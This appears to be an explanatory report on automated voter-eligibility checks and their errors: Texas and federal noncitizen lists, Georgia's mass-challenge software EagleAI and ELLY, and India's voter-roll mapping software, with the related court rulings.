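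The state already had proof of citizenship for some of these voters. Hundreds had registered through the Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driver's licenses. DPS requires applicants to prove citizenship or lawful presence and keeps copies of their documents. Celia Israel, the voter registrar in Travis County, asked the state to check the county's 97 flagged voters against those files. Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters with driver's license records* (2026) reports that 11 of them had already given DPS proof of citizenship. More of the 97 may be citizens, since the check could not clear anyone who had never shown DPS proof of citizenship.

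Travis was the only county that had asked. Christina Adkins, the state's elections director, gave two reasons for not checking the license records first. DPS already uses SAVE, so officials had not expected a substantial difference. DPS staff also have to check each record by hand, which would have left counties less time before the federal 90-day restriction on systematic removals took effect ahead of the March 3 primary.

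The concern about time was justified, since DPS took from May 4 to June 16, 2026, to check the whole list once the state requested it. A check of that length starting in late October would have ended around the time the restriction began. But the state could have kept the names on the rolls until after the primary, which would have left at most 2,724 doubtful entries among 18 million. Instead, counties asked voters for documents, and canceled some registrations, before anyone had checked the state's own files.

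Voting rights groups and several voters sued in March over the decision to skip that check. After DPS finished its review, Adkins told counties to reinstate the voters whose proof of citizenship it had found, without waiting for them to act. Adkins could not yet say how many there were, according to The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens...*. There was also no statewide total of the registrations that counties had canceled or of the flagged voters who were actually noncitizens.

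Adkins said SAVE contained "some inaccurate information" but that most of its data was consistent with what DPS had. Some flags were clearly right. SAVE helped counties find people who had truthfully stated on their applications that they were not citizens, but whom county staff had registered by mistake.

A U.S. passport in the DPS file proves that a flag was wrong, but agreement with DPS records is still weak evidence that the other flags were right. Someone who got a license while holding a green card and naturalized later could appear as a noncitizen in both the DPS and federal records.

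### Lists that federal agencies made themselves

SAVE provides citizenship information when a state requests it, and the state decides what to do about the voter. In 2026, the Trump administration also began producing its own lists of suspected noncitizens and pressed election officials to act on them.

To check voters' citizenship against federal records, the Justice Department asked all 50 states for their unredacted voter rolls, which can include birth dates, driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. Texas was among the states that agreed. The department sued many of those that refused. By late October it had filed at least 31 such lawsuits and won none, according to a judge's tally in Radcliffe (2026), *Judge Denies DOJ Request to Halt Counting of California Ballots*.

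In the summer, DHS announced that it had found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It asked the four states to respond but did not explain its method, according to NPR's *Trump's claims of 250,000 non-U.S. citizens on voter rolls...* (2026). Some state officials feared the government would use the numbers as a pretext to send law enforcement into vote counting. By August 25, DHS had indicated to the states that the data was preliminary (Joffe-Block and Parks, *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated*, 2026).

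Prosecutors had charged far fewer people. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt for Noncitizen Voters* (Elkind, Fifield and colleagues, 2026) found that the administration's nationwide effort had led to charges against 41 people for illegal voting or other election-related crimes. Charges undercount noncitizen registrations because prosecutors need evidence of a crime and some noncitizens end up on the rolls through a clerk's mistake, so the 41 cases do not disprove the larger figure. DHS's own retreat from that figure is better evidence that the first announcement was wrong.

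An anonymous USCIS whistleblower has described how staff then reviewed suspected voters for a project called the "Unlawful Voter Initiative." Senator Padilla's office (2026) released a letter summarizing the disclosure. According to the letter, managers told fraud investigators on August 21 to drop their other work and watch a training video. Hundreds of employees were to begin reviewing names four days later, each with a quota of 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes per person.

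According to the disclosure, DHS supplied voter data that had received "supplemental magic," and reviewers had to accept it as accurate. They were to use its registration and voting dates to decide whether someone might have voted unlawfully, and then create a federal law enforcement record on that person. A wrong date could easily incriminate a citizen. Someone who naturalized in May and registered in June would look like an unlawful voter if the file said they registered in April. According to the training materials, the data contained "a lot of U.S. citizens."

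The whistleblower also alleged that managers told staff to pose as voters on state lookup websites, and to continue after some staff questioned whether this was legal. These allegations come from one person, and two Democratic senators published them, but the disclosure includes screenshots and transcripts of the training, according to ABC News' *Voter probe may break state laws, wrongly implicate citizens, whistleblower alleges* (2026). DHS did not immediately respond to the allegations. Commenting on a related lawsuit earlier that month, DHS had said it was "laser focused on prosecuting and removing aliens who vote."

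If the account is accurate, the human review added little protection because reviewers had no time to investigate a conflict between two records and no authority to question the file they were given.

### The California list

In October 2026, the federal government gave California 48 hours to review a list of more than 20,000 registered voters whom the government considered likely noncitizens. When California declined to comply with the Justice Department's demands, the department sued the secretary of state and Los Angeles County's registrar. It asked a federal court to order officials to set aside the ballots of people on the list until their citizenship was verified.

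DHS said it had compared public voter records with federal records of "known aliens" and used commercial and other government data to confirm identities and "eliminate false positives." For matches it rated high confidence, USCIS looked for an alien number and then for signs that the person had naturalized or gained citizenship through a parent. A Justice Department spokesperson told Newsweek that staff had "manually verified" the roughly 20,000 people, but did not say that this had established their citizenship status.

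Commercial data helps only if it belongs to the right person. Suppose a data broker has merged a voter's records with those of a stranger who has the same name. Using the broker's data then adds the stranger's old address or identification number to the voter's record. A comparison with immigration files may find that several identifiers agree, because they all came from the stranger, and rate the match as strong.

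Los Angeles County was able to test the DOJ's "noncitizen" list because its files record where many voters said they were born. The list contained 7,035 records with addresses in the county, and 25.8% of a sample of them showed a birthplace in the United States, according to *LA County checked a sample of voters on DOJ's 'noncitizen' list* (Rivas, 2026). Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, a site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias, but the figures come from the county's court filing.

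Klasfeld's *Nearly 39% of DOJ's 'likely' noncitizens in LA were U.S.-born* (2026) reports a higher figure, from a county official's sample of 200 names. Sampling error for a sample that size is normally no more than about seven percentage points, so it probably does not explain the difference. The two figures may use different denominators. For example, if about a third of the records had no birthplace, 26% of all records would equal 39% of those that had one. The lower figure, 26%, is safer to use.

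Voters report their own birthplace, and the county called a U.S. birthplace "a strong indicator" of citizenship, not proof. If the reported birthplaces are right, at most about 74% of the sampled people could be noncitizens. The true share would be lower if the list also included naturalized citizens, whom a birthplace check cannot detect. The result also suggests a different kind of error from the one that affected Nel. A person born in the United States normally has no immigration file to go out of date, so the government had probably linked many of these voters to someone else's file.

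The county raised other problems in its filing. Federal analysts had started with a voter list more than a year old, from a source they did not identify. One federal official acknowledged in a declaration that some of the information might be "incomplete, outdated, or mismatched." The investigators rated their confidence in each match, but the county received no ratings and no explanation of why any individual was on the list it was sent. That list also lacked the county's voter ID numbers, so the county had to match the names to its own files by hand.

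More than 71% of the sampled people had never voted, 42.9% of the registrations were already canceled, and the county had mailed current ballots to only 45% of the sample, so the 20,000 names did not correspond to 20,000 ballots.

Some people on the list may well be noncitizens. Dan Dow, the district attorney in San Luis Obispo County, investigated 63 voters flagged in the county and had charged one by mid-November. Knutson (2026) reported in *Immigrant rights group finds dozens of U.S. citizens...* that an immigrant rights group told a court it had found dozens of citizens on the list. Neither number gives an error rate, because Dow's cases were still open and the group had not taken a random sample.

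### Pressure on officials and data for immigration enforcement

The Justice Department also wrote to every California county in October, warning that people who knowingly counted ballots from voters "identified by federal agencies as noncitizens" could be aiding a federal crime. NPR's *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (2026) reports that, shortly before Election Day, federal prosecutors sent several counties grand jury subpoenas for records of their responses to the department's demands. The department had not withdrawn those subpoenas by mid-November.

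The letter is hard to reconcile with what the same department told the Supreme Court a month earlier. It defended SAVE by writing that the system never definitively asserts that someone is not a citizen, and that any harm to voters comes from the states. In California, the department suggested that officials might commit a crime if they counted the ballot of a voter flagged by a federal agency. An official who takes that threat seriously has a reason to set the ballot aside without checking whether the flag is correct.

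An executive order that President Trump signed on March 31, 2026, creates a similar incentive nationwide. According to the Supreme Court's summary in August, the order directs DHS to send each state a "State Citizenship List" of its adult citizens, which states do not have to use. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize investigating officials who issue federal ballots to ineligible voters. The list might omit a naturalized citizen whose file is outdated, and an official worried about prosecution might treat the omission as evidence that the voter is ineligible.

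The Asian Law Caucus (2026) warned in a Supreme Court brief that the lists would also endanger citizens whose names do not follow common conventions, because name matching is more likely to fail for them.

Voter data also reached Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel's Palantir, new documents show* (Knutson, 2026) describes internal records that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through a lawsuit. ICE's investigators had received 50.6 million voter records from the Justice Department. Heather Honey, a senior DHS official who had long promoted false election claims, had received another 48.4 million from "independent sources."

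The investigators wrote in a July report that voter data from Missouri, Michigan, New Mexico, Connecticut, Georgia and Kentucky was "pending Palantir entry into ELITE." ELITE is mapping software that Palantir, a data analysis company, built to help ICE find and prioritize people for immigration enforcement. ICE's innovation lab had already added other data, which the investigators did not specify.

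The documents show preparations, but they do not show that anyone loaded the records into ELITE or used them to find a voter. Much of the data may have been public. In response to earlier allegations about ELITE, Palantir has said that it does not control or retain the data there. Even so, the plan shows how a matching error could spread beyond elections. A county can restore a voter's registration in minutes, but it cannot correct the same error once it has been copied into an ICE system.

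### What the courts decided

The League of Women Voters and other groups sued over the SAVE overhaul in September 2025. That November, U.S. District Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the system while the case continued, because the groups had not shown that they faced irreparable harm. On June 22, 2026, she struck down the expanded system.

Judge Sooknanan found that federal agencies had violated the data-sharing limits in the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and the law that governs how agencies make rules. The agencies issued public notices of the changes only after making them. The judge also held that the groups' members could suffer real injury, because a state might demand proof of citizenship or cancel a registration if Social Security's records were wrong.

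The government raised three main objections, which the Department of Justice later took to the Supreme Court:

- SAVE only reports whether it can confirm citizenship, so any wrongful cancellation is the state's doing and the groups have no case against DHS.
- A 1996 law requires DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal law that would restrict the sharing of that information.
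- The relevant limit in the Social Security Act covers only records that agencies collect under laws passed since October 1990, and Social Security collects its numbers under an older law.

DHS disabled the new features, but on July 7 a federal judge in Florida ordered it to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had a settlement with the agency. On September 4, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to leave Sooknanan's ruling in force. The majority held that the government's Social Security Act arguments were both too late and wrong, and that the 1996 law did not override that Act's limits. Judge Gregory Katsas, dissenting, thought the government would probably win.

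On September 25 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to put Sooknanan's ruling on hold. The majority reasoned that the ruling kept DHS from helping states with "individualized inquiries," which federal law allows even in the last 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had not considered the possible harm, including the risk that states would cancel the registrations of recently naturalized citizens.

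The majority's reason concerns only checks on individual voters, but its order also restored bulk uploads, which produce most of the flags. The immediate effect on removals was probably small because the election was less than 90 days away, as Votebeat's *Why the Supreme Court's latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect...* (2026) explains, but bulk checks can matter more between elections.

The government was less successful in defending its own lists. In October, a different judge in Washington ruled that the Justice Department had acted unlawfully by demanding unredacted voter rolls, comparing them with federal databases and telling states to remove suspected noncitizens. The ruling, covered in News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026), set aside the whole project, and the department has appealed.

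On October 28, U.S. District Judge David Carter refused to order California to set ballots aside. The department had requested this because workers cannot take a voter's choices back out of the count once they separate the ballot from its envelope. Carter answered that setting ballots aside would itself do lasting harm, and that the government could still prosecute anyone who voted illegally. He doubted that federal law allowed the lawsuit and relied on a Supreme Court doctrine that discourages federal judges from changing election rules shortly before a vote.

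Carter also found that the evidence was not reliable enough. *Federal judge cites 'attempted election interference'; rejects setting aside California ballots* (Sabalow, 2026) reports that Carter criticized the government for explaining only vaguely how it had made the list. An appeals court also rejected the department's request, and the Supreme Court declined to step in. The department dropped the lawsuit in early November.

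On November 2, the night before the election, U.S. District Judge Tanya Chutkan temporarily barred the Justice Department and DHS from sending election officials any more lists of suspected noncitizens. She found that neither department had legal authority to distribute the lists and that doing so violated the Privacy Act. The government had defended the lists as a way to enforce the ban on noncitizen voting. Under the order, DHS can still answer individual requests through SAVE, and prosecutors can still bring criminal cases (Matthews, 2026, *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists*).

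The Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security, et al., Applicants v. League of Women Voters* (2026) showed no further action by November 29. The September order will stay in force while the appeals continue, so states can keep using the expanded SAVE. Chutkan's injunction stops federal agencies from sending lists that states did not request. Neither order requires DHS to publish an error rate or a state to search its own license records before it writes to a voter.

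## Private software for mass challenges to voters

Federal agencies send election offices lists of suspect voters, and in most states private citizens can too. Protect Democracy's *Unraveling the rise of mass voter challenges* counts 46 states with laws that let people challenge a voter's eligibility. According to the Brennan Center, many of these laws began or expanded during Reconstruction as a way to suppress Black voters. Ms. Magazine's *A Jim Crow-Era Voter Suppression Tool Is Back* (2026) recounts that in 1946 Eugene Talmadge, a candidate for governor of Georgia, handed out challenge forms and urged supporters to strike three-fourths of the state's Black voters from the list.

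Talmadge needed many supporters to fill in those forms. With the right software, one person can now challenge thousands of strangers.

### Georgia's challenge law

A 2021 Georgia law, Senate Bill 202, explicitly allows any registered voter to challenge an unlimited number of other voters in the same county. ProPublica describes this explicit permission as unusual. The challenger gives the county board names and reasons, and the board decides whether the evidence justifies proceeding. If it does, the voter may have to defend the registration at a public hearing, according to the Brennan Center's *New Georgia Law Spurs Bogus Challenges to Voter Eligibility* (2024). The board can dismiss the challenge, remove the voter, or put the voter in "challenged" status, which leaves the voter's eligibility undecided until the voter tries to vote.

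A second law, Senate Bill 189, took effect in July 2024 and made challenges easier to win. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a challenge succeeds under the law if the challenger can prove that the voter died, moved, registered in another jurisdiction or registered at a nonresidential address. Software is well suited to finding nonresidential addresses, because it can look up how a county taxes a property much more easily than it can find out who lives there.

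Mass challenges began before either law passed. True the Vote, a Texas group, challenged 364,000 Georgia voters before two U.S. Senate runoffs in 2021, according to ABC News' *In Georgia, conservatives seek to have voters removed from rolls*. A federal judge later wrote that the group's challenges "utterly lacked reliability." True the Vote also built IV3, a web tool that helps volunteers check registrations and prepare challenges. After the 2021 law passed, six people challenged 89,000 Georgians, by ProPublica's count.

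### From public records to a challenge form

Rick Richards, a retired physician from the Augusta area, developed EagleAI (pronounced "eagle eye"), which appeared in 2023. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer who worked with Donald Trump to overturn the 2020 result, backed it, and her Election Integrity Network supplied many of the volunteers who used it. The program's known method is database matching, despite its name. Campaign Legal Center's *Election Subversion* (2025) describes how it compares the voter rolls with the postal change-of-address file, business records, newspaper obituaries and material copied from Google. The program flags suspicious-looking registrations, a volunteer looks for corroboration, and EagleAI fills in the challenge form.

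EagleAI can flag a registration over a misspelled street name. Richards told officials in Columbia County, Georgia, that the software had found 1.4 million "typos" in about 8 million registrations. 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls* quotes some of the detail, including 197,851 hashtags in the field for apartment numbers. Richards objected that such entries will not match other records. That is a fair complaint about data quality, but a "#" in front of an apartment number has no bearing on whether the tenant may vote.

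The Current's *New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (2024) reports that Richards also wanted election boards to use EagleAI to judge the challenges they received. A board that did so would be checking a claim against the same data that produced it. If an obituary belonged to someone else with the voter's name, the challenger and the board would both find it, and the board's check would seem to confirm the challenge.

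By 2026 Richards had replaced EagleAI with ELLY, short for "The Elector List," while his son promoted a related product, Psephos, to state governments. Richards presented ELLY to the Georgia State Election Board (2026) on June 3 and said it drew on more than 20 databases, including property tax records, obituaries and voter rolls from across the country. Of 8 million Georgia registrations, it had flagged 2.8 million, or 35%, as needing a look. The largest categories show how little a flag may mean:

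| Reason for the flag | Registrations | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---:|---|
| Full legal name missing | about 1.5 million | The voter left out a middle name |
| Moved, according to postal data | 657,385 | A relative's form covered the household |
| Voted before registering | 441,000 | The file gives the date of the latest update |
| Apartment number missing | 196,000 | The voter or a clerk omitted it |
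| Property classed as commercial | 73,000 | The voter rents in an apartment building |

In South Carolina, ELLY had an open case on every registration. Richards told the board this meant only that someone needed to look at them, not that all of them were invalid. But a tool that flags everyone does not help an office decide whom to check first. Its users have to choose which categories to pursue, and that choice largely determines which voters face a challenge.

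### Matching without identifiers

The ELLY program lacks voters' driver's license numbers, full birth dates and Social Security numbers, according to *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026). Without this data, ELLY can easily confuse people who share a name, as the old Crosscheck program did even with full birth dates.

Sara Ghazal, a member of the State Election Board, raised this at the June meeting. The Justice Department had referred to the board a case in which someone appeared to have registered and voted in two states. All three names matched, but personal identifiers showed that the records belonged to two different people.

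Richards replied that ELLY could find 990 of 1,000 problems in a population without such identifiers and needed Social Security numbers only for the other ten. He offered no test to support the figure. Even if it were right, it would not show how many names ELLY flags wrongly, since the 990 could be in a list of 1,100 names or 100,000. Richards said Ghazal's case showed the process working, because officials had checked the lead and dropped it.

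Anne Dover, the elections director in Cherokee County, Georgia, tested ELLY more directly by comparing its voting histories with the official records, and found the histories "consistently incorrect." The program flagged Dover's husband as a possible double voter and listed the wife of a county election board member as possibly dead, although she was alive. Dover then checked 50 voters whom ELLY had placed at nonresidential addresses, and all 50 flags were wrong.

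Some of these mistakes had an obvious source in tax codes, which can correctly classify an apartment building as a business but don't show whether people live there. Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026) quotes emails in which Dover reported that the program treated apartments and senior housing as commercial property and mobile home parks as agricultural land. The program also labeled some other homes as nightclubs or cocktail lounges.

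Dover's results don't establish an error rate for ELLY as a whole. If her 50 voters had been a random sample of the county's nonresidential flags, finding no correct flags would suggest that fewer than about 6% of them were right. But nothing indicates that she chose the voters at random, and other categories of flags may be more accurate. Georgia does have voters who list a post office box as their residence, which the state doesn't allow.

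An election office may need to correct a voter's address without removing the voter from the rolls. In 2024, a challenger brought an EagleAI list to the election board in Bibb County, Georgia. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024) reports that the board rejected the challenges, noting that everyone on a university campus shares an address and that people who are homeless or fleeing domestic abuse rely on post office boxes. Most of the people with changed addresses had not tried to vote in years.

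### Whether officials really decide

Richards acknowledges that ELLY produces false positives. He told Groves that it is meant to flag discrepancies and that election officials decide what to do about them. He made the same point to the State Election Board, adding that someone must check every obituary by eye and that a county could cut off a volunteer who abused the system.

This seems accurate as a description of the software, since ELLY cannot cancel a registration. Dover's test also shows that an official with access to better records can catch its mistakes. But how well this protects voters depends on what officials do when they receive a list, and Richards has advised both officials and his volunteers on that too.

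At the June meeting, Richards pulled up records of Georgians registered at post offices and said, "They should be canceled today." He proposed that counties give volunteers accounts to submit names directly, so that "they're not challenges" and officials could skip the challenge process. Each submission would take two minutes or less, so a volunteer could send at least 30 names an hour. The Campaign Legal Center, a voting rights group that opposes the software, also found a March presentation in which Richards told activists to take "friendly" officials coffee, donuts and about 50 cases. The activists would need to file formal challenges only if officials failed to act.

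Skipping the formal process would save counties time, but it would also remove the step where a challenger must state a case in public and the voter can answer it.

The State Election Board voted 3–2 on June 3 against linking to ELLY from its web page. John Fervier, the chairman, said he had not had a chance to use it and a link would amount to an endorsement. That same month, Larry Duckworth, an investigator for the board, sent Chatham County spreadsheets of about 220 registrations that ELLY had identified, with the instruction "PLEASE INVESTIGATE ALL." The county was now receiving names from the agency that can sanction county boards over their handling of challenges.

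Chatham County wrote to the voters. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) told the county on August 4 that its board would soon decide whether to remove those who did not respond. The federal 90-day restriction on systematic removals began the next day. The group argued that Georgia law assigns this work to the secretary of state, who may take such information only from organizations made up of election officials. It also said that using ELLY for free could violate a 2023 state ban on donated election services. Richards had answered a similar objection in June by saying that ELLY had no market value because nobody paid for it.

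In an earlier case in Florida, a private list also gained official weight. According to the Brennan Center, the state's elections director forwarded to local officials roughly 10,000 questionable matches that a third party had compiled with EagleAI.

After the November 2026 election, Max Clavijo, a member of both the Forsyth County, Georgia, election board and Mitchell's network, used ELLY data to challenge dozens of ballots, including four that he suggested came from dead voters. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026), in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead*, found that all four were alive and that one was 24 years old. The board, which decides such challenges, rejected his. Its other members provided the review that Richards describes, but the case also shows that holding office does not ensure that someone will check a flag before acting on it.

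### How many challenges succeed, and what they cost

In July 2026, the Brennan Center published the broadest count of voter challenges. It sent public records requests to 42 state and local offices in nine states and also used court filings, news reports and election board meetings. According to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections*, the center found at least 185,232 challenges in 2024, of which officials accepted at least 5,477, or about 3%. Georgia accounted for nearly half of the challenges.

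Both numbers are minimums because some offices refused to provide records, others had incomplete ones, and offices might not be legally required to track challenges. "Accepted" challenges include removals as well as cases in which officials marked a voter inactive or otherwise made voting harder.

The 3% does not measure what share of the challenged voters were ineligible. The Associated Press article *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* reported in October 2024 that barely 1% of the Georgians challenged since July had lost their registration or been placed in challenged status, mostly because counties were disregarding the challenges. Some of the voters who kept their registration may well have moved. A board can also accept a challenge against an eligible voter who never replies.

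Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* used a different method and found a higher removal figure. It followed about 35,000 challenged records in several states, and about 15% were later off the rolls, mostly in Florida. The cause was unclear, and routine maintenance could explain many of these removals. Colorado Newsline notes that Georgia itself contacted about 875,000 people in 2023 because they had changed address or gone several years without voting. That is more than a hundred times the number of voters successfully challenged there in 2024.

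Reviewing mass challenges takes up election offices' staff time, whatever the outcome. In 2022, Gwinnett County, Georgia, assigned five to ten experienced employees to review 37,000 challenges from one organization, VoterGA. The employees worked on the challenges all day, six days a week, and the challenges did not lead to the removal of any ineligible voters. At ten minutes per name, a list of that size would take about 6,200 hours to review, or three years of work for one full-time employee.

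Eligible voters may have to work out what a notice means and how to prove who they are. Some give up and don't vote. The Brennan Center also found that some voters learned they had been removed from the rolls after the deadline to register again. EagleAI users challenged a military veteran who had registered at his barber shop while he was homeless.

### Rules that limit mass challenges

Under a personal knowledge requirement, the challenger must know something about the voter beyond a database entry. Software users find this rule the hardest to meet, and some states and counties have refused EagleAI submissions because of it. In Forsyth County in 2024, the board dismissed a batch of challenges because the challengers did not know enough about the data behind them. The rule would exclude some accurate evidence, such as a genuine obituary for a stranger, but an election office can still treat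 the obituary as a tip and look up the death record itself.

A cap of 50 names per person would have limited the six people who challenged 89,000 voters in Georgia to 300 in total. A group with thousands of volunteers could still divide a list among them, but each volunteer would have to sign a challenge.

Senate Bill 189 lets challengers start the removal process closer to an election than the federal 90-day limit, and critics warned that counties might wrongly conclude they could approve bulk challenges within those 90 days. Richards argues that the limit does not apply to registrations that were defective from the start, including those without a full legal name. But federal law does not list a missing middle name as a reason for removal. A citizen's challenge also does not shorten the federal two-election wait for a suspected mover who has not confirmed the move in writing.

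Some states also prohibit frivolous challenges. Penalties may deter someone who invents evidence, but they are harder to apply to a volunteer who believed what the software displayed. If challengers had to disclose the tool, the sources and the fields that matched, a board could at least see when an accusation of double voting rested only on a matching name.

These rules do little when an activist hands a spreadsheet of voters to a friendly official, because no one has filed a challenge. Counties could close that gap by logging every outside list as a challenge and checking it against their own records before writing to any voter on it. In Chatham County, that would have meant checking about 220 names.

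## India's automated flagging of voters

India's national election authority used its own software to screen voters across entire states, then summoned millions of them to hearings. By contrast, ELLY flagged 35% of Georgia's registrations, but those voters heard nothing unless a county chose to act.

The Election Commission of India (ECI) announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of voter rolls in June 2025. Every voter fills in a new form, and the commission builds a fresh roll from the forms instead of correcting the old one. The commission started in Bihar and extended the revision in October to 12 more states and territories, including West Bengal, which held a state election in 2026.

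By mid-December 2025, the commission's software had flagged 13.1 million voters in West Bengal (17% of the state's voters) and 23.5 million in Madhya Pradesh (41%). The commission did not publish these numbers. They come from internal summaries obtained by The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists.

### Linking voters to a twenty-year-old roll

In Bihar, voters who were not on the roll from the previous intensive revision, about two decades earlier, had to prove their eligibility with documents. For the next 12 states, the commission offered an easier route called mapping. Voters who could find themselves or a relative on the old roll, which dates from 2002 to 2004 depending on the state, would not have to show documents. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said the burden of proof was shifting "from the citizens to the database."

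The commission first digitized the old paper rolls. In West Bengal, where most entries were in Bengali, software converted them into English. Booth-level officers, each responsible for about a thousand voters in one polling area, then linked each household to the old roll and typed the details from the new forms into a phone app. Software compared these details with the digitized roll. It marked voters with no link as "unmapped" and voters whose link looked wrong as having a "logical discrepancy."

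A state-level official told the Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitization, which might be 95% accurate in one state and 60% in another. Even a character recognition program that reads 98% of characters correctly will get a 15-letter name entirely right only 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. Matching software can tolerate small differences, but the commission has not published how much difference it allows. West Bengal had about 77 million voters, so an error affecting one in a hundred would falsely flag about 770,000 people.

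The state's chief electoral office admitted to "sporadic errors in conversion of the 2002 electoral rolls into CSV," a spreadsheet format, in a December 29 internal letter to district officials that The Reporters' Collective quotes. Officials had begun summoning unmapped voters to hearings two days earlier. Some voters were marked as unmapped even though they or their parents were on the paper roll. The office allowed local officers to excuse those voters from the hearings.

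### The rules behind a "logical discrepancy"

The checks that flagged 13.1 million people in West Bengal applied to voters who did have a link to the old roll. The Collective lists five:

| What the software flags | How an eligible voter can trigger it |
|---|---|
| The relative's name differs from the old roll | One record has "Chattopadhyay," the other "Chatterjee" |
| More than six voters cite the same ancestor | A man's two children and five grandchildren all cite him |
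| A parent is less than 15 or more than 45 years older | The father was 46, or the old roll has the wrong age |
| A grandparent is less than 40 years older | Two generations in a row had children at 19 |
| The voter's gender does not fit the name | An officer ticked the wrong box |

Some of these checks have a sensible purpose. If 40 people with nothing else in common all name the same man as their grandfather, some of the claims may be false. But a limit of six people per ancestor is low in a system that lets grandchildren cite a grandparent.

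Spelling differences caused much of the trouble. Members of the Oraon tribal community often write their surname "Xalxo," but the software converted the Bengali spelling to "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also flagged people who had shortened "Mohammed" to "Md" or "Sheikh" to "Sk." According to Krishnan's column *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*, Kalyan Banerjee, a lawyer and member of parliament, told the Supreme Court that his son's registration was in doubt because "Banerjee" is an anglicized form of "Bandopadhyay." A list of name variants like the one ERIC uses would have recognized many of these names as matches.

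The age rules also contradict each other. A mother who had a daughter at 19 passes the parent check, and so does the daughter if she also has a child at 19. The grandchild is 38 years younger than the grandmother and fails the grandparent check.

In Uttar Pradesh, officials described stricter limits to The Reporters' Collective, under which a voter must be 18 to 45 years younger than a parent and more than 50 years younger than a grandparent. A family would fail the grandparent test if its last two generations had children at an average age of 25 or younger. A Supreme Court order on West Bengal gives the upper limit for parents as 50 years. Karnataka could apply up to 11 categories of discrepancy, according to Fathima and Singaravel's *Explained*, so the same family could pass in one state and get a notice in another. An age-gap check in Karnataka also flagged twins. In *Twins flagged as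 'logical discrepancy' in Karnataka's SIR, as lakhs get notices*, Kava and Sheth found that many recipients could not tell why the software had flagged them or what proof would satisfy officials.

### What is known about the software

The Collective found no written manual for the mapping checks, and the commission did not answer its request for one. In Uttar Pradesh, lists of flagged voters began appearing in officers' phone apps around December 18, about a week before the deadline for the draft roll. One officer who had finished the work learned on December 21 that it had to start again. In at least one state, the commission kept changing the software during the revision. The reporters relied heavily on anonymous officials, but for the Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal investigation they used off-the-record claims only when at least three officials independently confirmed them. They also watched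 the app in use.

The commission already had another program for finding people registered twice. The Reporters' Collective traces it to a 2016 clean-up scheme. By 2018 it was part of ERONET, the system that registration officers use. It searches for entries with similar names, relatives' names, addresses and ages, and can compare photographs. The commission's manual required officials to check each suspected duplicate locally and offer the voter a hearing before deleting an entry.

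The commission did not run this program in Bihar. The journalists made their own comparison and found 1.435 million suspected duplicates on Bihar's final roll, including 340,000 entries that matched exactly on name, relative's name and age. Some of those entries probably belong to different people.

When these findings came up in the Supreme Court, the commission said on November 24, 2025, that the program's results had been "variable" and that many suspected entries "were not found to be duplicates." Eight days later, according to the Collective, the commission switched the program back on in the 12 states without the checks in its manual. Booth-level officers had to mark each entry "verified" or "uncollectable," with no written instructions on how to decide.

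Only part of this system can accurately be called AI. The limits on ages and on voters per ancestor are fixed rules that require only simple arithmetic. According to the Collective, the duplicate search uses machine learning. Software that reads scanned pages and converts one script into another often uses trained models too, but the commission has not disclosed its methods. Publishing the rules would have immediately exposed the conflict between the age limits.

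### From a flag to a hearing

At first, a booth-level officer who knew a voter's family could dismiss a mismatch, such as a father listed as "Sheikh" on the 2002 roll and "Sk" on his daughter's new form. The number of flagged voters in West Bengal fell from 13.1 million to 9.5 million by January 2, and the commission told reporters that only 2.4 million of them would receive notices. It did not explain how officials had resolved the other cases.

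The numbers had risen again by January 19, 2026, when the Supreme Court put the discrepancy category at about 13.6 million voters and the total number of notices at about 14 million, according to SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR*. The Pioneer's *SC directs EC to display names on logical discrepancies list in WB* gives 12.5 million for the category. By January 24, three weeks before the final roll was due, officials had prepared more than 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million, and about 3 million voters had attended hearings.

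Only a constituency's electoral registration officer has the legal power to decide who is on its roll. The commission told the court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that these officers signed each one "after application of mind." Two of the officers told the Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Four people sharing 4,000 notices over eight hours would have under 30 seconds for each. A senior state official said officers printed a whole area's notices from ERONET with one command. Booth-level officers who could have dismissed small errors sent notices anyway because they feared being blamed for a mistake.

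These accounts are anonymous and come from one state, and the commission did not respond to them. But the Supreme Court raised a similar concern about Delhi in September, when it asked the commission to explain notices that *SC flags mechanical SIR notices in Delhi* (Mohanty, 2026) describes as mechanical and machine-generated. Recipients there included the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, and a former deputy prime minister, L. K. Advani. Delhi's chief electoral officer replied that a notice does not mean deletion (The New Indian Express, *Delhi SIR*, 2026). Four days after the hearing, the commission announced that booth-level officers would collect flagged voters' documents at their homes.

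The court's January order had made the West Bengal hearings somewhat fairer. Officials had to post the names of flagged voters at local government offices, allow ten more days for documents, let a representative attend and give each voter a receipt. The order did not address the software's rules or error rate.

### How judges and tribunals ruled

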